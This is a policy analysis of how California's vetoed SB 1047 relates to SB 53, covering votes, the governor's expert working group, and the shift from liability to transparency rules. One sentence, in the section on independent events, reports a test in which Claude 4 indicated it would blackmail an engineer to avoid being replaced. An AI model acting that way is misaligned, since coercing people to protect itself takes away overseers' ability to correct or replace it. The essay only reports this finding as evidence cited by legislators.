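# Whether the defeat of California's SB 1047 paved the way for SB 53

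## What were SB 1047 and SB 53, and what is claimed about the link between them?

SB 1047 and SB 53 are California bills on the safety of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote both. SB 1047 would have required developers to guard against catastrophes and let the state's Attorney General sue those that failed to. Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed it on 29 September 2024. SB 53 is narrower. It requires developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents, but largely lets them choose their own precautions. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025.

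Largely the same groups sponsored both bills. In California, a bill's "sponsor" is usually an outside group that proposes it, helps draft it and lobbies for it. When Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, his office named three sponsors in *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of a research nonprofit; Encode Justice, a youth-led advocacy group now called Encode; and Economic Security California, which campaigns on economic policy. According to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), Encode and Economic Security California's advocacy arm also sponsored SB 53, along with the Secure AI Project, an AI safety policy group.

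SB 1047 and SB 53 had the same author and two sponsors in common, and SB 53 became law after SB 1047 was defeated. This history suggests that the first bill, or its defeat, helped bring about the second, but that is harder to establish than it may seem, partly because it combines several claims that need different evidence.

### How a California bill becomes law

The California Legislature has two houses, a 40-member Senate and an 80-member Assembly. A bill starts in its author's house, where committees hear and amend it before the full house votes, and the other house then does the same. If the second house changes the text, the first must vote to accept the changes, a step called concurrence. An ordinary bill needs 21 votes in the Senate and 41 in the Assembly, according to the California Capitol Museum's *Life Cycle of a Bill*. Bills that cost the state money also face the suspense file,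 a holding list from which each house's appropriations committee releases some bills and quietly drops the rest. Both of Wiener's bills went through it.

The governor can then sign the bill, let it become law unsigned, or veto it. A veto sends the bill back to the house where it began, and two-thirds of the members of each house can still enact it, according to the article reproduced in Justia's *California Constitution*. The Legislature has not overridden a veto since 1979, according to the California Globe, so in practice a legislator whose bill is vetoed has to start again with a new one.

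That custom matters a good deal here because the Senate first passed SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1, according to LegiScan's *Votes* (2024), more than the 27 votes that make two-thirds of the Senate, yet Newsom's veto still ended the bill. An explanation of SB 53 therefore has to account, above all, for the change in Newsom's decision between September 2024 and September 2025, since legislators had already shown that they would pass a stronger bill.

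### Timeline

The votes on SB 53 below come from the roll calls in LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Wiener publishes SB 294, an outline of a frontier AI safety law without working provisions |
| February 2024 | Wiener introduces SB 1047 |
| 21 May 2024 | The Senate passes SB 1047, 32–1 |
| Late August 2024 | The Assembly passes an amended SB 1047 and the Senate concurs |
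| 29 September 2024 | Newsom vetoes SB 1047 |
| 7 January 2025 | Wiener introduces SB 53 |
| 27 February 2025 | Wiener amends SB 53 into its first narrow version |
| 28 May 2025 | The Senate passes SB 53, 37–0 |
| 17 June 2025 | The governor's working group publishes its final report |
| 8 and 17 July 2025 | Amendments expand SB 53 into a disclosure law |
| 2 and 5 September 2025 | Further amendments narrow it |
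| 12 September 2025 | The Assembly passes SB 53, 59–7 |
| 13 September 2025 | The Senate concurs, 29–8 |
| 29 September 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53 |
| 1 January 2026 | SB 53 takes effect |

The final Assembly vote was 59–7, but some sources give other counts. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses, for example, printed 45–7, with a note that the roll call was not yet available.

When the Senate passed SB 53 unanimously in May 2025, the bill held little more than two pieces salvaged from SB 1047: protection for whistleblowers, and a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups. The duties that make SB 53 a frontier safety law were added in July, after that vote. The July version also required annual audits, starting in 2030, in which an outside body would check whether a developer follows its own safety commitments. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer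 Protection, in its July analysis *SB 53*, explained that the late date would give an auditing industry time to grow. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), which sets the successive texts side by side, shows that the final version dropped the audits. Eight senators opposed SB 53 when they voted on it as a disclosure law, while only one had opposed SB 1047 on its first passage, so the votes give no sign that the Senate had become more favorable to regulation in the meantime.

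### What the two bills contained

In the form that reached Newsom, SB 1047 covered models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million. Before training one, a developer would have needed a written safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down completely. CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) lists the other main provisions: a ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling critical harm, yearly outside audits from 2026, reports of safety incidents to the Attorney General, whistleblower protection, CalCompute, and a Board of Frontier Models to approve changes in the law's scope. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) that the Attorney General could have held developers liable if models under their direct control caused harm or an imminent threat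 to public safety. Penalties could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing used in training, and 30 percent for a repeat offence. The bill took a liability approach to regulation, which sets duties of care and exposes a developer to legal action if it breaches them and harm follows.

SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations to define a frontier model, but puts its main duties on large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding year. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, and must publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new model. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.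 Frontier developers of any size must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Such incidents include loss of control over a model that results in death or injury. The law also protects whistleblowers and allows civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), called it "very light-touch". The law takes a transparency approach, requiring developers to disclose what they do about safety without prescribing the measures they must take or how safe a model must be.

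### What the veto rejected and what it promised

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected to the bill's use of cost and computing power to decide which models to regulate. He wrote that this threshold would miss smaller, specialised models that might be just as dangerous, and could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data, and that it applied stringent standards to even "the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing, and he thought SB 1047 lacked that basis.

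He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. "Safety protocols must be adopted," he wrote, and consequences for bad actors "must be clear and enforceable". He disagreed with people who thought California had no role, and said a California-only approach might well be justified, especially if Congress did nothing. He promised to work with the Legislature and outside experts on a way forward, "including legislation and regulation". On the same day he announced that three scholars, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, would help develop guardrails. They later led the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models (the "working group").

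Newsom's promise included no date or specific provision, and a governor who sincerely wanted "safety protocols" could have kept it in many ways. But it made a flat refusal in 2025 harder to explain.

Some supporters of SB 1047 thought Newsom's stated reasons for vetoing it were a pretext. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that a bill that also covered smaller models would obviously have been less likely to be signed. He attributed the veto to some mixture of worry about the industry, lobbying and presidential ambition. He also pointed out that a duty to adopt safety protocols was the core of the bill Newsom had just vetoed.

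SB 53 gives this suspicion some support. The law that Newsom signed has the same computing threshold he had criticised, plus a revenue test that exempts smaller companies from its main duties, and those duties apply regardless of where a model is used. Two of his objections therefore went largely unanswered. He may never have held them very firmly, or he may have objected to a crude threshold only when it triggered heavy duties. The second reading is more charitable and fits the texts equally well. The working group's report did respond to his complaint about evidence, and a yearly review of the definitions by the California Department of Technology partly meets his call for adaptability. Mowshowitz expected Newsom to turn to rules on particular uses of AI, but SB 53 regulates the developers of the largest models.

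Senator Scott Wiener said in his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill* that he would have welcomed the governor's criticisms of SB 1047 while there was still time to amend it. A year later, at the signing of SB 53, he thanked Newsom for "working with us to refine the legislation". The first remark is a political grievance and the second a courtesy, but together they suggest that the governor's office took part in drafting SB 53 in a way that it had not with SB 1047.

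### Three claims and the counterfactuals they need

The claim that SB 1047 "paved the way" for SB 53 can mean at least three things. Each depends on a different view of what would have happened if one event had gone differently.

The campaign claim is that the effort to pass SB 1047 helped SB 53 to pass. Its counterfactual is a California in which Wiener never introduced SB 1047, so there were no hearings on it, no coalition and no veto, but AI and national politics developed much as they did. If that California would still have had a comparable law by January 2026, the claim is false. If the law would have come later, or been weaker, or not passed at all, the claim is true to that degree. Wiener made an early version of the claim on the day of the veto. He said that the debate had advanced the issue of AI safety, forced the major labs to be specific about the protections they could offer,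 and brought new groups into the argument. This is weak evidence, because it was a forecast by the losing side before SB 53 existed, but it is useful as a guide to what to look for.

The veto claim is that the defeat itself helped SB 53, beyond any help from the campaign for SB 1047. One way to test this is to imagine that the Assembly's appropriations committee had let SB 1047 die on the suspense file in August 2024. The coalition and the publicity would have been much the same, but Newsom would have written no veto message, made no public promise and perhaps convened no working group. The veto claim holds if SB 53 would have had a worse chance in that case than it had after the veto. Comparing the veto with a signature is less useful, because the veto was trivially necessary for SB 53: if Newsom had signed SB 1047, Wiener would have had no reason to write the later bill in the form it took.

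The better-off claim is that California ended up with a better result than if Newsom had signed SB 1047. Judging this claim requires a standard for "better". SB 1047 would by default have taken effect in January 2025, but after the veto developers went another year without either law. To make up for that year, SB 53 would have to be better designed, more durable against lawsuits and federal intervention, or easier for other states to copy. Someone who thinks liability is the point of AI regulation will expect more of SB 53 than someone who fears it will hold back innovation.

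A person can consistently accept some of these claims and reject others. Wiener made a form of the campaign claim in the same statement in which he rejected the better-off claim, calling the veto a setback that left everyone "less safe". The veto claim could also be true and the better-off claim false, if the veto opened the way to a law worth less than the bill it blocked.

### The proposed causes

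The Office of the Governor, in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), credited the working group's report and did not mention SB 1047. A governor has good reason to praise experts he chose, so the credit proves little. Better evidence would be that provisions entered SB 53 only after the report and followed its advice closely, or that people who had distrusted SB 1047 trusted the report. If Wiener had already written the same provisions into SB 1047, the group did more to make the bill politically safe for Newsom to sign than to shape its content. Either way, the group's influence would support the veto claim, because Newsom set up the group in response to his veto.

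The simplest rival explanation is that SB 53 passed because it demanded less, and would have passed in 2024 had Wiener tried it then. Evidence for this would be that opponents objected to the provisions that were later dropped, and relented as they were dropped. But weakening SB 1047 was not enough by itself to get it signed. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) describes an April 2024 version that required some developers to certify under penalty of perjury that they could reasonably exclude hazardous capabilities in a model, and that created a new state division to supervise them. Wiener had removed both provisions by the end of August, and Newsom vetoed the bill anyway. If content decided the outcome, the limit of what Newsom would sign lay somewhere between the final SB 1047 and SB 53. The defeat may still have helped SB 53 pass if it taught Wiener where that limit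 was.

Company positions changed as well. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, supported SB 53, though trade groups such as TechNet still opposed it or wanted amendments. If companies eased their opposition before the bill's content became weaker, they must have had some other reason, such as practices they had since adopted or a fear of something worse. If they did so afterwards, the change was mostly an effect of the weaker content, and listing it as a separate cause would be double counting.

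Federal preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, became a real threat in 2025, when Congress considered barring state AI laws. This may have pushed California to legislate while it could, or to show that states would not give way. Statements by legislators and Newsom at the time would support this explanation, as would faster work on SB 53 when the threat was greatest. When Newsom signed SB 53, his office cited the federal government's failure to act. But he had said nearly the same in his SB 1047 veto message a year earlier, so this does not by itself show that the events of 2025 influenced him.

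The door-in-the-face effect is a greater willingness to grant a moderate request after refusing a larger one. It can only work on people who refused the larger request. Most senators had voted for SB 1047, so the candidates are Newsom and the companies that fought the bill. Evidence for the effect would be that they compared SB 53 with SB 1047 and saw the smaller bill as a concession that deserved one in return, and that similar people who had never faced SB 1047 were harder to persuade. Relief at a milder bill would look much the same from outside, so it is difficult to tell whether the effect or SB 53's weaker content made them more willing to accept it.

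According to the ratchet account, SB 1047 created commitments, coalitions or expectations that were hard to reverse, and later laws built on them. SB 53 did build on SB 1047 in some ways. The Assembly committee wrote that SB 53 drew inspiration from SB 1047, the European Union's AI Act and the working group's report, and both the computing threshold and CalCompute carried over. But the same senator wrote both bills and could easily have reused parts of the first. The ratchet account also requires that retreat be difficult, which would be supported by evidence that someone wanted to abandon a position taken in 2024 but found it too damaging to do so. Such evidence would support the campaign claim even if the veto contributed nothing.

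The last possible explanation is independent events. AI systems grew more capable during the year between the two decisions, and researchers published new findings about their behaviour. By September 2025 the Assembly committee could cite a test, unavailable when Newsom wrote his veto, in which Anthropic's Claude 4 indicated that it would blackmail an engineer after learning that it would soon be replaced. Similar laws in places that never had an SB 1047 would support this explanation, as would officials saying that new evidence of danger had changed their minds. If such events would have been enough by themselves to produce SB 53, the campaign claim and the veto claim both fail, however much of its text SB 53 took from SB 1047.

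## What did the governor's working group change?

Newsom convened the working group on the day of the veto to supply the evidence he thought SB 1047 lacked. In *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (California Governor's Office, 2024), he asked the group's three leaders for an empirical analysis of what frontier models could do, where their abilities were heading and what risks followed. He also said he would take up the matter again with the Legislature in its next session.

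Fei-Fei Li, Jennifer Tour Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar co-led the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Li, a computer scientist, co-directs the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence. Chayes is dean of the computing college at the University of California, Berkeley. Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, was president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, in December 2024. That month, the *Update from the Co-Leads of the Joint California Policy Working Group* set out a timetable for a draft report in early 2025, a round of comments, and a final report by summer for the governor and the Legislature to consider.

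The working group released its draft on 18 March 2025 and received more than 60 responses, mostly from academia, business and civil society. The co-leads and 20 other scholars published the final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), on 17 June. It added new evidence of risk, a discussion of free-speech limits on compulsory disclosure, and sharper criticism of rules that rely on computing power alone. Wiener then had a little under three months before the Legislature's final votes.

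### Had the co-leads opposed SB 1047?

In Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener's *Scaling Laws* (2025), a podcast episode recorded after SB 53 became law, Wiener said the group included two opponents of SB 1047 and one person who was "more sympathetic". He did not name them.

Li opposed SB 1047. In August 2024 she objected in *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm...* (Li, 2024) that the bill would hold a model's original developer liable when someone else misused it. She thought the shutdown requirement would deter programmers from building on open models, which anyone can download and modify, and so would damage academic research. She also called the bill's threshold arbitrary. But she supported AI legislation in principle and offered to work with Wiener on a better bill. On the day of the veto, Fortune (2024) described her as a "vocal opponent" and noted that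 her AI startup, World Labs, had raised $230 million.

The second opponent is harder to identify. In their statements for the veto-day announcement, Chayes stressed innovation and academic research, Cuéllar stressed both benefits and risks, and neither mentioned SB 1047. None of the three co-leads signed *Open Letter*, a petition with 228 signatories that asked Newsom to veto the bill. Wiener may have known their views from private conversations, but these public statements confirm only Li's opposition.

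Other critics of SB 1047 worked on the report. Joseph Gonzalez, a Berkeley computer scientist who signed the petition and warned that the bill would kill open-source development, became a senior adviser. Ion Stoica, listed first on the petition, reviewed the draft. Their involvement made it harder to dismiss the group's advice as the work of SB 1047's supporters. It also meant that Newsom, when he chose the group, could expect it to recommend something milder than SB 1047.

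### How the group reasoned

The working group accepted modelling, simulation, adversarial testing and historical comparison as evidence, alongside harms that had already happened. Bommasani and colleagues pointed out that people can predict a nuclear weapon would do great damage without watching one explode. If the group had required observed harm, Newsom's demand for evidence could have become a reason to wait, since nobody had yet seen a frontier model cause a catastrophe.

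The working group took up a problem of timing described in an international scientific report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Officials who act early may choose measures that turn out to be useless, but those who wait may be too late. The group therefore favoured rules that produce evidence. Disclosures, outside tests and incident reports would help the state decide whether it needed stricter rules later. People could accept such rules whether they thought catastrophic risk was unproven or urgent.

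The group supported this with cases from other industries. Tobacco companies confirmed the dangers of smoking in their own research while publicly casting doubt on them. ExxonMobil's researchers modelled future warming fairly accurately while the company called such projections speculative. The group concluded from these cases that the public needs access to what companies know, and that outsiders must be able to check what companies claim. It drew a lesson about timing from the early internet. By 1988, when a student's program called the Morris worm compromised 5 to 10 percent of connected machines within a day, the insecure design that let it spread was already hard to change. The group also described successes such as seat belts, which saved lives without making cars less useful.

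Some commenters on the draft pointed out an obvious weakness in the comparison with tobacco, which is that AI companies already publish safety reports and invite outside testing. The group replied that it was not attributing the tobacco companies' motives to AI developers. Its argument rests only on the weaker claim that a company knows more about its product than anyone else and has commercial reasons to be selective about what it reveals.

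The group called its approach "trust but verify". It argued that regulation should start with what developers can disclose, because they know their models best. In a 2024 transparency index that the group cited, major developers averaged 31 percent for openness about how they reduce risks and 15 percent for openness about their models' effects once in use. Outside assessors and employees with legal protection for raising concerns would verify what developers disclosed. Incident reports would reveal harms that nobody had predicted before release.

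The group accepted that any simple threshold would be imperfect. It thought computing power was a useful first filter, because developers can estimate it before training, but a poor measure of risk by itself. It also warned against generic measures of a company's size, because a small developer can build an influential and possibly dangerous model. It gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example.

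### What SB 53 took from the report

The comparison below uses the September 2025 text as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection summarised it.

| The group's advice | SB 53 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Developers disclose their safety practices | Large frontier developers publish a safety framework, with redactions for trade secrets and security | Adopted |
| Developers disclose how they protect model weights, the files that hold a trained model | The framework must cover the security of unreleased weights | Adopted |
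| Developers disclose tests made before release, including outside testers' access and independence | Large frontier developers publish summaries of their risk assessments and say how far outsiders were involved | Weakened |
| Oversight covers models that developers use internally | Large frontier developers send summaries of these risks to the Office of Emergency Services in confidence | Adopted, without publication |
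| Companies disclose how they acquire training data and how widely people use their models | No such duty | Omitted |
| Third parties assess risks | The framework describes the developer's approach to using third parties, but the law requires no third-party audit | Weakened |
| Independent researchers who test models in good faith have legal protection | No such protection | Omitted |
| Whistleblower protection extends to dangers that break no law | Protection covers warnings of catastrophic risk, but only from employees whose work concerns critical safety incidents | Adopted for a narrow group |
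| Developers must report incidents and users may; the definition starts narrow | Frontier developers must report critical safety incidents and members of the public may | Adopted |
| Computing power is only a first filter, and generic measures of company size are best avoided | A computing threshold, then a revenue threshold for the main duties | Partly contrary |
| The state can update thresholds and replace the measures behind them | The Department of Technology recommends changes each year and the Legislature decides | Weakened |

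SB 53 follows the working group's report most closely on safety frameworks and incident reporting, and least closely on giving outsiders more power to check a company's claims. The best-known example of the latter is the audit requirement, which legislators added in July and removed in September. The group had called third-party assessment essential but had not proposed that exact clause. The Assembly committee turned the general advice into annual audits. On outside assessment, the group wrote mainly about researchers who test models and risk losing access, or even facing legal action, under companies' terms of service. It described protection for these researchers in more detail, but that protection does not appear in the committee's summaries of the July or September text.

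The revenue threshold departs less clearly from the group's advice. The group advised that a threshold should match a law's purpose, and accepted that a revenue test could suit a law meant to spare startups. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gave that purpose in July when it proposed a threshold of $100 million, which had risen to $500 million by September. A developer with a powerful model and modest revenue would therefore avoid the main duties, a gap the group had illustrated with DeepSeek.

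Most of these ideas had already been in Wiener's SB 1047, which the group noted had aimed in part at transparency about safety. The channel for members of the public to report incidents appears to be new. The group mostly took ideas that Newsom had vetoed as part of a larger package and recommended them on its own authority, without the bill's liability provisions.

That omission angered some people who wanted stronger rules. Stein and Harris (2025), in *California Governor's Report Sidesteps AI Liability*, complained that the group had not substantively considered liability, and feared that legislators would now expect Newsom to veto any liability bill. David Evan Harris had reviewed the draft. The group did discuss lawsuits, but mostly as a costly result of secrecy that disclosure could help companies avoid. Legislators could therefore quote the governor's experts at length in support of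 a transparency law, but found little to quote in support of a liability law. But the veto had already discouraged a second liability bill, so the report probably reinforced that caution more than it created it.

### How the report could legitimise the bill

The report let Newsom explain why he signed SB 53 a year after vetoing SB 1047 without conceding that the veto had been a mistake. He could say that he had asked for evidence, experts had provided it, and the new bill followed their advice. In *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*, Newsom (2025) gave much the same account, calling the report a "roadmap" for regulating frontier AI and writing that SB 53 built on it. He did not mention SB 1047. The message is good evidence that the report gave him political cover, but weaker evidence that he needed it, because he would have cited the report even if he had already decided to sign.

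The report might also have made SB 53 credible to people who had fought SB 1047. The best example is Li, who had publicly attacked the earlier bill. In the Office of the Governor's signing announcement, she, Chayes and Cuéllar jointly gave SB 53 measured praise, saying it "moves us towards" the principles in their report. But Li may not have changed her mind, because her two main objections no longer applied. SB 53 has no shutdown requirement and does not make developers liable for other people's misuse. The statement also appeared too late to influence any vote.

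Trade associations were harder to win over, and the report did little to gain their support for SB 53. In March 2025 Megan Stokes of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents technology companies, praised the draft report in LAist's *Newsom's AI panel wants more transparency from companies and testing of models*. But by September her association opposed SB 53, the bill meant to implement the report, unless Wiener amended it further. The Chamber of Progress, another industry group, opposed the bill outright, and one of its directors had signed the 2024 petition against SB 1047. The committee cautioned that some groups might not have had time to respond to the latest amendments.

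The working group may have done more to reconcile SB 1047's supporters to a smaller bill. Koji Flynn-Do, a co-founder of the Secure AI Project, told LAist that the group's draft had something for both sides. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had endorsed SB 1047, wanted more specific proposals but called the draft progress. Two comments are thin evidence, but safety groups did go on to sponsor and support SB 53.

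The group's recommendations also gave legislators a text to bargain from. When the Assembly committee strengthened the bill in July, it presented several changes as further recommendations from the group, including audits and a duty to disclose the level of capability at which a developer would consider a model dangerous. This made the additions easier to defend, but in September legislators dropped the audits, whistleblower protection for contractors and the Attorney General's power to update the law's scope to meet opponents' concerns. The group had not endorsed a bill or ranked its recommendations, so opponents could bargain over each one separately. Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, told CalMatters for *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* that the governor's office had helped shape the final amendments. Newsom's staff may not have wanted these particular cuts, but his office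 helped finish a text that was further from his experts' advice than the July version.

Finally, the report made a second veto more awkward. Newsom had asked for the report himself, so a veto would have looked like a rejection of his own experts. Senator Scott Wiener took advantage of this by crediting the governor's working group in the headline of his 9 July press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Newsom could still have praised the report and vetoed SB 53 for departing from it, perhaps over the revenue threshold. The report probably did put pressure on him, but how much is a guess, since none of his statements suggests that he wanted to veto the bill and felt unable to.

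### Did the report change minds?

The working group's effect on Wiener's timing is the best documented. He said on the podcast that he had kept SB 53 uncontroversial at first and had planned to consider additions once the report came out. When the draft appeared in March, he said his office was considering which recommendations to include. He amended the bill on 8 July, three weeks after the final report, and named the report as his source. He needed little persuading that developers should disclose their safety practices, but the report gave him a good idea of how much he could ask of Newsom.

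Newsom probably did not need much persuading either. He had written in his veto message that the state must adopt safety protocols, and the working group he then convened included a known critic of SB 1047. A report in favour of moderate regulation was therefore likely.

The group could have reached a different conclusion, however. Jonathan Mehta Stein, who then chaired the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, an advocacy group, read the March draft mainly as advice to wait and see. In June he and Harris likened Newsom's decision to commission a report to the delaying tactics of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, and noted that the report had arrived more than halfway through the legislative session. If the final report had advised waiting, Newsom would have had expert support for vetoing a disclosure law, and Wiener would have had much less reason to propose one. Instead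 the group found enough evidence to justify some rules immediately, and the Legislature passed SB 53 in the same session. The report most likely justified a decision Newsom was already open to making, and helped him make it in 2025 rather than later.

The working group is still the most direct causal link between the veto and SB 53. Newsom announced the group in the same document as the veto and asked it for the analysis he said SB 1047 lacked. Wiener held back most of his new bill until the group reported, then used its recommendations, and Newsom cited the report when he signed. The people involved described each of these steps. Anthropic's support for SB 53, the threat of federal preemption and the new evidence about AI capabilities could all have happened without a veto.

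The link between the veto and SB 53 is weakest in two places. First, Newsom might have commissioned a similar group anyway. The state already worked with Berkeley and Stanford under an executive order he had issued in 2023, and he presented the new group as an extension of that partnership. But if SB 1047 had died quietly in committee, he would have had no obvious need to offer an alternative by the next session. Second, nobody can know whether he would have signed SB 53 without the report. The case that the veto led to SB 53 is therefore stronger for the bill's content, which Wiener openly based on the report, than for Newsom's signature.

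## Did the shift from liability to transparency make SB 53 passable?

The working group gave Newsom a reason to sign a frontier AI law in 2025, but SB 53 was also much milder than the bill he had vetoed, which alone might explain his signature. Wiener came close to this view in the podcast episode by Frazier and colleagues. He described SB 1047 as a liability law, under which a developer that skipped its safety testing would be exposed to liability if something bad happened. "That didn't fly," he said, so SB 53 is a transparency law.

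Wiener wrote both bills, so his explanation deserves weight, but it doesn't identify who objected to liability. The Legislature passed SB 1047 with liability in it, and Newsom did not criticise that part in his veto message. He objected to "stringent standards" and wrote that bad actors should face severe consequences. Whether lighter content made SB 53 passable depends on which provisions the new bill relaxed.

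### The two texts compared

SB 53 covers most of the same subjects as SB 1047, but it mostly requires developers to disclose information where SB 1047 required them to take specific actions. The SB 53 column of the table follows the law itself, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). The SB 1047 column relies mainly on the summary by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection and on *California's SB 53*, a comparison by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank that works on data policy.

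| Subject | SB 1047, as vetoed | SB 53, as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million; operators of computing clusters | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; the main duties fall only on those with revenue above $500 million |
| Before training | A written safety protocol, cybersecurity safeguards and reasonable measures to prevent critical harm | No separate duty; large frontier developers must publish and follow a safety framework |
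| Before release | Assess the risk of critical harm and make reasonable efforts at safeguards; no release if the risk is unreasonable | Publish basic facts about the model; large frontier developers add summaries of their risk assessments |
| Shutdown | Developers must be able to shut a model down completely | No provision |
| Third-party audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, to the Attorney General | Within 15 days, to the Office of Emergency Services; within 24 hours to an appropriate authority if lives are in imminent danger |
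| State access to safety plans | The Attorney General can demand an unredacted copy | Developers may redact secrets and must keep the original for five years |
| Enforcement | The Attorney General can sue over harm or an imminent threat, and seek damages and court orders | The Attorney General can sue large frontier developers over disclosure failures or breaches of their own frameworks |
| Maximum penalty | 10 percent of the cost of training computation, then 30 percent for repeat offences | $1 million per violation |
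| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors, advisers and board members | Employees whose job is to deal with the risk of critical safety incidents |
| CalCompute | A state consortium plans the cluster | Much the same plan, which starts only if the Legislature funds it |

Few companies have to do much under SB 53. The San Francisco Public Press, a nonprofit newsroom, counted five in the Bay Area that meet both thresholds: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. SB 53 places no duties on companies that rent out computing power, whereas SB 1047 would have required them to check whether a customer meant to train a covered model, with fines starting at $50,000 for violations.

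### How each bill enforces its rules

SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable measures against critical harm and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of it. The Attorney General could have sued a developer that violated either rule if its model then killed or injured people, damaged property or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum penalty rose in proportion to the cost of the computing used to train the model. For a model that took $100 million of computing, it would have been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. The Attorney General could also have sought punitive damages. A court would have had to decide what a reasonable developer would have done, with little settled practice to go by.

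SB 53 has no such standard. The Attorney General can sue a large frontier developer if it fails to publish or submit a required document, makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its own compliance, fails to report a critical safety incident, or fails to follow its own safety framework. A statement made in good faith does not count as false or misleading if it was reasonable at the time.

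SB 53 requires developers to follow their published frameworks, which makes the promises in them legally binding. If a developer promises in its framework to test every new model for its ability to help make a biological weapon, then skips the test to meet a launch date, the Attorney General can seek a penalty even if the model never harms anyone. In this respect SB 53 is easier to enforce than SB 1047, whose largest penalties required harm or an imminent threat.

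But suppose the framework describes only a weak test, the developer carries it out as described, and someone then uses the model to kill hundreds of people. The developer may have complied fully with SB 53. Under SB 1047, the Attorney General could have argued that the developer's precautions were unreasonable. SB 53 gives victims no claim of its own, but it does not displace other laws under which they can bring claims, and a published framework might serve as evidence of what the developer knew.

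A developer can also lawfully lower its own standards. If it makes a material change to its framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. The law therefore does little to stop a company from openly weakening its commitments, though it does discourage secret violations.

Wiener has made the law sound weaker than it is. On the podcast he agreed that a company with no safety policy could simply say so and suffer the embarrassment. The enacted text requires large frontier developers to write a framework describing how they approach ten listed subjects, from cybersecurity to the risks of using their models internally. The law sets no minimum for any of the ten, so a framework could be thin. Smaller frontier developers need no framework but must still report critical safety incidents. The clause on civil penalties does not mention these developers, so it is unclear what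 would happen if they failed to report.

### How SB 53 changed during 2025

Wiener started SB 53 with what he called the two least controversial pieces of SB 1047, CalCompute and the whistleblower protections, and added the disclosure duties on 8 July. The bill changed again nine days later, after he agreed to amendments that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection set out in its July analysis. Several of these additions had been removed by the final vote in September.

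| Provision | 8 July | 17 July | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue threshold for the main duties | None | $100 million | $500 million |
| Deaths or serious injuries in the definition of catastrophic risk | More than 100 | More than 50 | More than 50 |
| Third-party audits | None | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Ability to shut a model down | No provision | Developer says whether it has it | No provision |
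| Maximum penalty | Left blank | $10 million | $1 million |
| Whistleblower protection for contractors | Yes | Yes | No |
| Theft of model weights | Report every case | Report every case | Report only if it leads to death or injury |
| Risk assessments of internal use | Published | Published | Summarised to the state in confidence |

The July committee mostly made the bill stricter. It wanted audits because it thought a company assessing itself was like a student grading their own exam. Auditors would have checked compliance and reported any part of a developer's safety protocol (later called the framework) that was too unclear to test. The committee made one important concession, adding the revenue threshold at a figure Anthropic had recently used in its own proposal for transparency rules.

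Legislators began weakening SB 53 on 29 August, when the Assembly's appropriations committee amended the bill and released it from the suspense file, according to the San Francisco Public Press. More changes had followed by 5 September. In its September analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed 13 ways the bill had narrowed since July and said the changes were meant to address opponents' concerns. Less noticed changes included a ban on local rules for how frontier developers handle catastrophic risk and an exemption for lawful federal government activity.

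The reduction in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million lowered the limit only for repeated, knowing violations that created a material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe. In the July version, a first knowing violation that created such a risk already had a limit of $1 million, and lesser violations had limits of $100,000 or $10,000. A developer could also avoid a fine for a first minor violation by correcting it within 30 days. The final law replaced these tiers with fines of up to $1 million, scaled to severity, and removed the chance to correct violations. It therefore allows a larger fine than the July version for a knowing violation that endangers nobody. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association complained in a joint letter that a developer might have to pay $1 million for a paperwork error.

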